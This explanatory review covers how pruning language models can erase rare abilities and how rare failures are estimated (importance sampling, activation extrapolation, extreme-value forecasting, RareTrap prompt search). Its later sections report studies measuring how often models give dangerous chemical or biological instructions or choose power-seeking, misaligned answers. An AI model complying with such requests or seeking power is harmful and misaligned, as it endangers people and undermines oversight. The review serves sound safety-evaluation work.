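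In *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026) pruned neurons from models specialised in mathematics or code. Removing about 10% of the neurons most specific to the task destroyed performance. Removing the least specific 10% lowered a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's accuracy only from 94.5% to 92.2%. With the least specific 30% removed, the model still got 68.7% of answers right, but nearly all its responses repeated themselves or failed to end, which accuracy does not measure.

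### Coverage over many attempts

A wrong answer from a pruned model may mean that it can no longer solve the problem or only that it succeeds less often. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, separate these cases by sampling hundreds of answers per problem. Their measure, pass@k or coverage, is the share of problems with at least one correct answer in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-q)^k$. With 512 attempts, a problem whose $q$ has fallen from 50% to 1% still has a 99.4% chance of being solved at least once. If $q$ falls to 0.1%, the chance is 40%.

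They narrowed the feed-forward blocks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by removing neurons from every expert, but they kept all the experts. The table shows coverage over 512 attempts as a share of the original model's.

| Neurons removed | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| 30% | 97.5% | 67.6% |

Both benchmarks contain programming problems, but LiveCodeBench's are harder. The original model's responses averaged 3,489 tokens on LiveCodeBench and 270 on HumanEval+. Someone who tested only on HumanEval+ would have concluded that removing 30% was almost harmless.

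To test whether pruning had made every problem harder to the same degree, Song and Zheng randomly discarded some of the original model's correct answers until its average accuracy matched the pruned model's. With 40% of neurons removed, this procedure predicted 92.1% coverage of a set of competition mathematics problems, but the pruned model's actual coverage was 63.3%, so the damage was concentrated on some problems.

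They also looked at 28 LiveCodeBench problems that the original model had solved in every attempt. After 30% pruning, accuracy was 65.0% on the half with shorter original responses and 29.9% on the half with longer ones. Accuracy before pruning did not predict this difference, since it was 100% on both halves. Long responses indicate difficulty but not necessarily rarity, so these results do not directly measure the loss of rare abilities.

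Deleting whole experts did much less harm. With half its experts gone, the same model had 92.8% of its original accuracy and 100.6% of its original coverage, averaged over four benchmarks. This comparison favours expert pruning, because each token still passes through as many experts as before, whereas narrowing the blocks reduces the computation per token. With 80% of the experts gone, the model needed 1,319 attempts to match the coverage that the original reached in 20 on the competition problems.

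### Redundant parts and unrepresentative calibration data

Some rarely used experts seem redundant. *PRIME* (2026) found that 24.5% of the experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B were almost unused on its calibration data. In Lasby and colleagues' tests, deleting a quarter of this model's experts by any of the three scores barely affected its programming performance. In Song and Zheng's tests, a model with half its experts pruned by frequency solved the same 29 of 30 competition problems as one pruned by EAN.

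Low use on one dataset is weak evidence that an expert is redundant. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) compared the 64 most-used experts in each layer on encyclopedia text and on code. The two sets overlapped by 16%, compared with 25% expected for random sets, and almost no expert was completely unused. In *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026), deleting the least-used quarter of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts reduced performance on mathematical reasoning by more than 10%. A few rarely used experts, such as the super experts that produce massive activations, are indispensable for a different reason.

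The choice of calibration data can therefore determine which abilities survive. When Lasby and colleagues calibrated on web text instead of code, programming accuracy fell sharply, in several cases to zero. Tseng and colleagues compared the experts deleted after calibration on two programming datasets. The number of experts deleted in both cases, divided by the number deleted in either, averaged about 0.6, so roughly a quarter of the deletions differed. Different random samples from the same dataset gave a ratio above 0.95, so consistent deletions across samples do not show that the dataset is suitable.

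Small differences in which experts are removed can matter. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) used one method to replace half of DeepSeek-V2-Lite's experts with constants, calibrating it separately on two general collections of text. The two sets of removed experts were 86% the same, yet the model's accuracy on a broad knowledge test was 23% after one calibration, about chance, and 41% after the other. The calibration data also determined the constants, so the choice of experts may not explain the whole gap.

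In *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026), by contrast, switching the calibration domain replaced about a quarter of the selected experts but changed final accuracy by only 1.0–1.6 percentage points. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*, report that English calibration text preserved the performance of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in seven languages. They also found that varied text resembling the model's original training data worked at least as well as text resembling the test, and that adding more text of the same kind helped little beyond a small sample.

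If an engineer knows which domain pruning has harmed, adding examples from that domain to the calibration data can help. *Modality-Aware Expert Pruning for MoE-Based Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) traced poor performance on questions about charts to calibration images that included few charts. Adding chart examples and pruning again raised accuracy by 13.9 percentage points and barely changed results on two other tests. In *OMP-MoE* (2026), Qwen3-30B with half its experts scored 89.8% on school mathematics after calibration on mathematical text, slightly above the full model's 89.1%. These gains come from choosing different experts to delete, so they require the original model and examples from the domain.

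### What an audit needs

If pruning leaves a benchmark score unchanged, the deleted parts may have been redundant, or the benchmark may contain no tasks that require them. To find out which, an auditor can run the original model on a large and varied body of text and collect the inputs on which it uses those parts. If the pruned model does equally well on these inputs, the parts were probably redundant. If the parts are rarely active on the benchmark, the benchmark score doesn't show whether they are redundant.

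The tests should also cover more than general knowledge. In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) deleted half the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B with Wanda. The model kept 84% of its original performance on knowledge questions but only 40% on reasoning. They also found that good performance after compression did not reliably indicate that safety, fairness or privacy had survived.

A compressed model and its original should be tested on the same questions and compared on each one, because gains on some questions can cancel losses on others in the average. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) collected 1,707 published comparisons between compressed models and their originals. The share of questions that only one of the two models answered correctly was typically about five times the difference in their accuracy. The two models had identical accuracy in 145 comparisons, but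 in 128 of these they got different questions right.

Failing to detect a difference does not establish that two models are equivalent. Singh recommends declaring a margin $m$ in advance and testing whether the difference in accuracy lies within it. If the models are in fact equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a share $p_d$ of questions, the number of questions required is

$$n = \frac{(1.645+0.842)^2\,p_d}{m^2}.$$

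This gives an 80% chance of passing the test at the 5% significance level. On the knowledge test MMLU, $p_d$ is typically 0.14, so a margin of 2 percentage points requires 2,164 questions, and a margin of 1 point requires four times as many. Testing the models on separate samples of questions would require 7,727 questions for the 2-point margin. Singh audited 16 published claims of equivalence, and none declared a margin or included the individual answers needed to check the claim.

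Even a test of this size would miss the loss of a rare ability. If only one question in 10,000 requires the ability, losing it completely lowers overall accuracy by 0.01 percentage points, and a random sample of 2,164 questions has about an 80% chance of containing no such question. The auditor therefore needs a separate set of questions for each rare domain, large enough to measure the change in accuracy in that domain by itself. With the same $p_d$, a margin of 5 points requires 347 questions per domain.

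For serious errors, such as complying with a dangerous request, a margin of several percentage points is too wide. If the pruned model makes no new errors of this kind on 3,000 relevant inputs, the auditor can be 95% confident that their rate is below about one in 1,000. This bound holds only for inputs like those in the sample. It also weights all such errors equally, whereas expected shortfall would give more weight to the worst.

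## Estimating rare failures and their contribution to tail risk

Banks describe the risk of rare, large losses with two numbers that work equally well for a model's errors. Both require choosing a small fraction $\alpha$ of inputs, such as 1%. Value at risk is the smallest loss that at most a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs exceed, and expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$. If $L$ is the loss on a random input,

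$$\text{VaR}_\alpha = \min\{\ell : P(L>\ell)\le\alpha\}, \qquad \text{ES}_\alpha = \frac1\alpha\int_0^\alpha \text{VaR}_u\,du.$$

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 on every input, and removing one component adds 8 to the loss on one input in 100,000. The mean loss rises from 2 to 2.00008. The tail measures were all 2 before the removal, and the table shows their values after it.

| Worst fraction of inputs | Value at risk | Expected shortfall |
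|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 2.008 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2.08 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2 | 2.8 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 10 |

Value at risk over the worst 1 in 100,000 would stay at 2 even if the failure added 8,000 to the loss instead of 8. Expected shortfall does depend on the size of the failure, but it rises sharply only if the fraction of worst cases being averaged is about as small as the failure's probability.

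Estimating the probability of a rare failure from random inputs takes a large sample. If a failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000, testing 100,000 inputs gives a 63% chance of seeing it at least once, and raising that chance to 95% takes about 300,000. With $N$ inputs and a failure probability of $p$, the relative standard error of the estimated probability is about $1/\sqrt{Np}$, so reducing that error to 10% for this failure takes about 10 million inputs.

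Estimates of expected shortfall are just as noisy. In a sample of 100,000 inputs, the worst 1 in 100,000 is a single input, so the estimate is 10 if the sample includes a failure and 2 if it doesn't.

### Searching for failing inputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared ways of estimating these probabilities with far fewer samples than direct sampling would need. They used small language models with one, two or four layers and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings or English words drawn by frequency. The rare event was the model ranking a particular token as the most likely next token. They ran each model on 4.3 billion random inputs to get reference probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They then limited each estimation method to about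 65,000 runs of the model.

The first approach, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution in which the failure is more common, then corrects for the change. If $\pi(x)$ is the original probability of input $x$ and $q(x)$ the new one,

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}(x\text{ fails})\right].$$

Suppose a model fails whenever the input contains a trigger that normally occurs once in 100,000 inputs. If we sample inputs so that half contain the trigger, each failure counts as $0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002$. A sample of 1,000 inputs will contain about 500 failures, which gives an estimate of $500 \times 0.00002 / 1000 = 0.00001$ with a relative standard error of about 3%. Sampling inputs at their normal frequency would require about 100 million inputs for the same precision.

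The hard part is finding a good $q$ without knowing the trigger. Wu and Hilton's first version uses gradients to find tokens that raise the target's score and samples them more often, treating each position separately. Their second version changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs with a high target score. It can find combinations that the first version misses, for example when the target's score is high only if the last two tokens are the same.

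### Extrapolating from activations

Importance sampling gives an estimate of zero if the search finds no failing input. Wu and Hilton's other approach avoids this by extrapolating from activations on ordinary inputs. For quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), they recorded about 65,000 activations from just before the model computes its token scores, and split each into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder. Combining every first part with every remainder gives 4.3 billion artificial activations, and the estimate is the share that would produce the target token. QLD assumes that the two parts are independent, although the split guarantees only that they are uncorrelated. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

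The loss for an estimate $\hat p$ of a true probability $p$ is $p/\hat p - \ln(p/\hat p) - 1$, which is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table shows average losses.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
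| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and the random walk had the clearest advantage in the largest model. QLD improved only up to a point when given many more samples, and it remained worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption was the main problem.

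They still consider extrapolation worth developing, because search can't feasibly find some failures. If a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, finding an input that produces a particular output would be infeasible, but the probability of that output would be easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

A rarely active feature could make extrapolation fail in another way. This is an inference from how the methods work, not a result that Wu and Hilton report. Suppose that the activation along some direction normally follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that a feature adds 10 to it on one input in 100,000, and that the model fails above 8. The true failure probability is about 1 in 100,000. A sample of 65,000 activations has about an even chance of missing the feature, and a bell curve fitted to a sample without it would put the probability of exceeding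 8 at less than one in a quadrillion ($10^{15}$). Even with unlimited data, the feature would raise the fitted standard deviation only from 1 to 1.0005, because it adds almost nothing to the variance, like the rare switch in the first section. Recombining activations would not help if none of them contained the feature.

### Scoring estimates as an auditor would receive them

Wu and Hilton's loss is infinite for an estimate of zero. They therefore adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the reference probabilities, which replaced zeros with a small positive number. An auditor who wanted to estimate an unknown probability could not do this. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the unadjusted estimates with a loss that stays finite at zero:

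$$p^{\,a-2}\int_{p}^{\hat p}\frac{t-p}{(t+\varepsilon)^{a}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite. With $a = 1.5$, overestimates and underestimates by the same factor receive about the same penalty, and a larger $a$ penalises underestimates more. Setting $a = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ gives Wu and Hilton's loss.

Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the published QLD code and added their own method, GA-AMLS. It starts with 2,000 activations from ordinary inputs and sets a threshold that keeps roughly the 40% closest to producing the target token. It copies these to get back to 2,000, then moves the copies randomly while keeping them plausible and above the threshold. It repeats these steps, raising the threshold each time, until the activations produce the target, then multiplies the surviving fractions to estimate the target's probability. An event with a probability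 of 1 in 100,000 takes about 13 rounds, since $0.4^{13}$ is about 0.000007.

With $a = 1.5$, the ranking of the two approaches reversed.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD, corrected | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Much of the difference probably arises because importance sampling often gave estimates of zero for the rarest targets. At the $\varepsilon$ used here, estimating zero for an event with a probability of 1 in 10 million gives a loss of about 334, while a tenfold error gives a loss of about 3. Importance sampling's losses fell steeply when Parulekar and Liu raised $\varepsilon$, so it may still be the better choice when its search succeeds.

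The best activation method depends on which errors matter most. QLD tends to overestimate, so it beat GA-AMLS at all three sizes when $a$ was 2. GA-AMLS had less overall bias but took at least 300 times as long to run. Its errors also varied more between targets. In repeated tests, their standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, depending on the model and inputs, compared with 0.6 to 1.8 for QLD.

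The reference probabilities are noisy too. An event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the estimate of its probability has a relative standard error of 48%. When Parulekar and Liu excluded the least reliable targets, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at $a = 1.5$.

GA-AMLS also requires an assumption about how often extreme activations occur. On 12 targets with hexadecimal inputs, assuming a bell curve made the estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the targets. The heavier-tailed distribution used in the main tests reduced this to 8%. On two other kinds of input, the choice of distribution made little difference. A fit to typical activations can therefore miss the tail, but Parulekar and Liu did not test whether rare features were responsible.

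### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

The methods above assume that the model always gives the same output for an input. Deployed language models usually choose tokens at random, so a query that got a harmless answer may get a harmful one when repeated. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that it produces a harmful answer. Testers can use this probability to identify the queries most likely to produce a harmful answer, even if none has produced one yet.

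Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches. To forecast $Q(n)$ for a large deployment, Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $r$ into a score, $-\ln(-\ln r)$. They assume that the highest scores follow a Gumbel distribution, one of three shapes that extreme-value theory allows for the largest values in a sample. The logarithm of the share of queries above a score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it, which amounts to

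$$-\ln Q(n) = C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from the fit. In the invented example below, the first two rows are measured and the other two are forecasts.

| Number of queries, $n$ | $-\ln Q(n)$ | $Q(n)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16 | 0.0000001 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 0.000006 |
| 10,000 | 9 | 0.0001 |
| 100,000 | 6.75 | 0.001 |

Small risks accumulate over queries as they do over tokens. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%.

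For the main test, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. They measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence or keyword. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal distribution to all the test queries instead of just the top ten.

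The extreme-value method had an average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude when forecasting the highest elicitation probability in deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries, compared with 2.4 for the log-normal fit. The extreme-value forecasts were within one order of magnitude 72% of the time. If that percentage and the 1.7 average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The extreme-value method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit.

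The gap was wider when they forecast how often a query's keyword probability would exceed a high threshold, using test sets in which this almost never happened. Extreme-value forecasts made from 1,000 queries were off by a factor of about 6 on average, and log-normal forecasts by a factor of about 11,000. This is further evidence that a curve fitted mainly to ordinary cases can badly misestimate the tail. The results were similar when they forecast how often a system prompt, such as one that sets up a health assistant, would lead a model to choose power-seeking or other misaligned answers to multiple-choice questions.

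### Sequential sampling over prompts

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) introduces RareTrap, which moves towards the rare event in stages, as GA-AMLS does, whereas forecasting extends a trend beyond the data. RareTrap changes prompts instead of activations, so it needs only a model's responses. It draws 200 random numbers and converts them into 40 tokens using the token vectors of another model, the surrogate. The resulting prompts need not form sentences.

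RareTrap uses a form of sequential Monte Carlo to estimate how often a model gives responses of at least 20,000 tokens, or responses that repeat themselves almost completely. It starts with 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 with the worst responses. It then makes small random changes to these prompts to obtain 900 more whose responses are at least as bad as the least bad of the 100, and repeats the process. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the longest tenth of the first set of responses had at least 637 tokens, and the longest tenth of the second set had at least 1,267. In the third set, 93% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability of a response that long is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.93$, or 0.93%.

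Eshra and colleagues found both behaviours in all ten open-weight models they tested. For six of these models, the table shows the estimated probability of a 20,000-token response, first using the model itself as the surrogate and then using the small model Qwen3-0.6B.

| Model | Own surrogate | Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.5% | 38.5% |
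| Nemotron Nano 9B | 54.5% | 0.93% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33% | 0.39% |

They tested two frontier models only for overlong responses. GPT-5.4 reached 20,000 tokens on about 1.3% of prompts, nearly always by using the entire limit on hidden reasoning and returning no visible text. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 0.034% at high reasoning effort and 0.023% at medium effort, where the threshold was lowered to 6,000 tokens. A safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts to Claude, so the Claude figures describe the model and its filter together.

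Many of these events were common enough to measure directly. The Nemotron estimate used 2,800 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about 26 failures. The staged search helps more with Claude, where 3,700 random prompts would have produced about one failure. Eshra and colleagues compared RareTrap with direct sampling in four cases, and the average estimates agreed within the margin of error. They make no claim about its accuracy for much rarer events, where direct sampling could not check it.

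### Unfamiliar inputs and new mechanisms

Each of these probabilities depends on both the model and the distribution of inputs. Switching the surrogate changed Nemotron's estimate nearly 60-fold. Changing only the formula that turns random numbers into token vectors lowered its median response length from the 20,003-token limit to 592 tokens. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a way to compare models on the same prompts, not as failure rates in normal use. Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, which would not hold if attackers adapted their queries to the model.

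Wu and Hilton suggest using a distribution broad enough to give some probability to every input that might occur in deployment. This could reveal that a catastrophic output is possible, but the output's probability under that distribution would not be its frequency in deployment.

A forecast can also fail even if the distribution stays the same, because a different mechanism may dominate the tail. Suppose that one query in 50,000 uses a trick that almost always succeeds. A test set of 1,000 queries has a 2% chance of including the trick, so the ten highest scores will usually come from ordinary queries. The invented forecast above puts the highest elicitation probability among 100,000 queries at about 0.001, but those queries have an 86% chance of including the trick, which would raise the highest probability to nearly 1. A good straight-line fit to the test data would not reveal this problem.

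Errors in a failure's estimated probability can cause errors in expected shortfall. In the example at the start of this section, the failure has a probability of 1 in 100,000. An estimate of 1 in a million would lower the calculated expected shortfall over the worst 1 in 100,000 from 10 to 2.8. A tenfold overestimate would leave it at 10, because failures already fill the whole tail, but would make the expected shortfall too high over a larger fraction, such as the worst 1 in 10,000.

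### From a probability to a component

None of these methods identifies the component behind a failure, but some provide inputs on which a researcher could run ablations. Importance sampling and RareTrap produce failing inputs, and Jones and colleagues' scores identify the riskiest queries. The extreme activations that GA-AMLS finds are less useful for ablation because they may not correspond to any real input.

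How a researcher can use failing inputs depends on whether a component causes the failure or prevents it. If the intact model fails, the researcher can collect failing inputs once, then remove components one at a time to see which removals stop the failure. If a removal also damages ordinary outputs, it is weak evidence that the component caused the failure, because the removal may have stopped the failure by breaking the model in general.

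In the example at the start of this section, the component prevents the failure, as a part deleted in pruning might. Searching the intact model for failures would find nothing, so the researcher has to search the model without the component and run both versions on the inputs found. The difference between the two versions' importance-weighted failure rates estimates how much removing the component raises the probability of failure. The losses on the same weighted inputs, together with the losses on ordinary ones, give the change in expected shortfall, here from 2 to 10. Each component needs a separate search, so testing all of a large model's thousands of experts or millions of neurons would be impractical.
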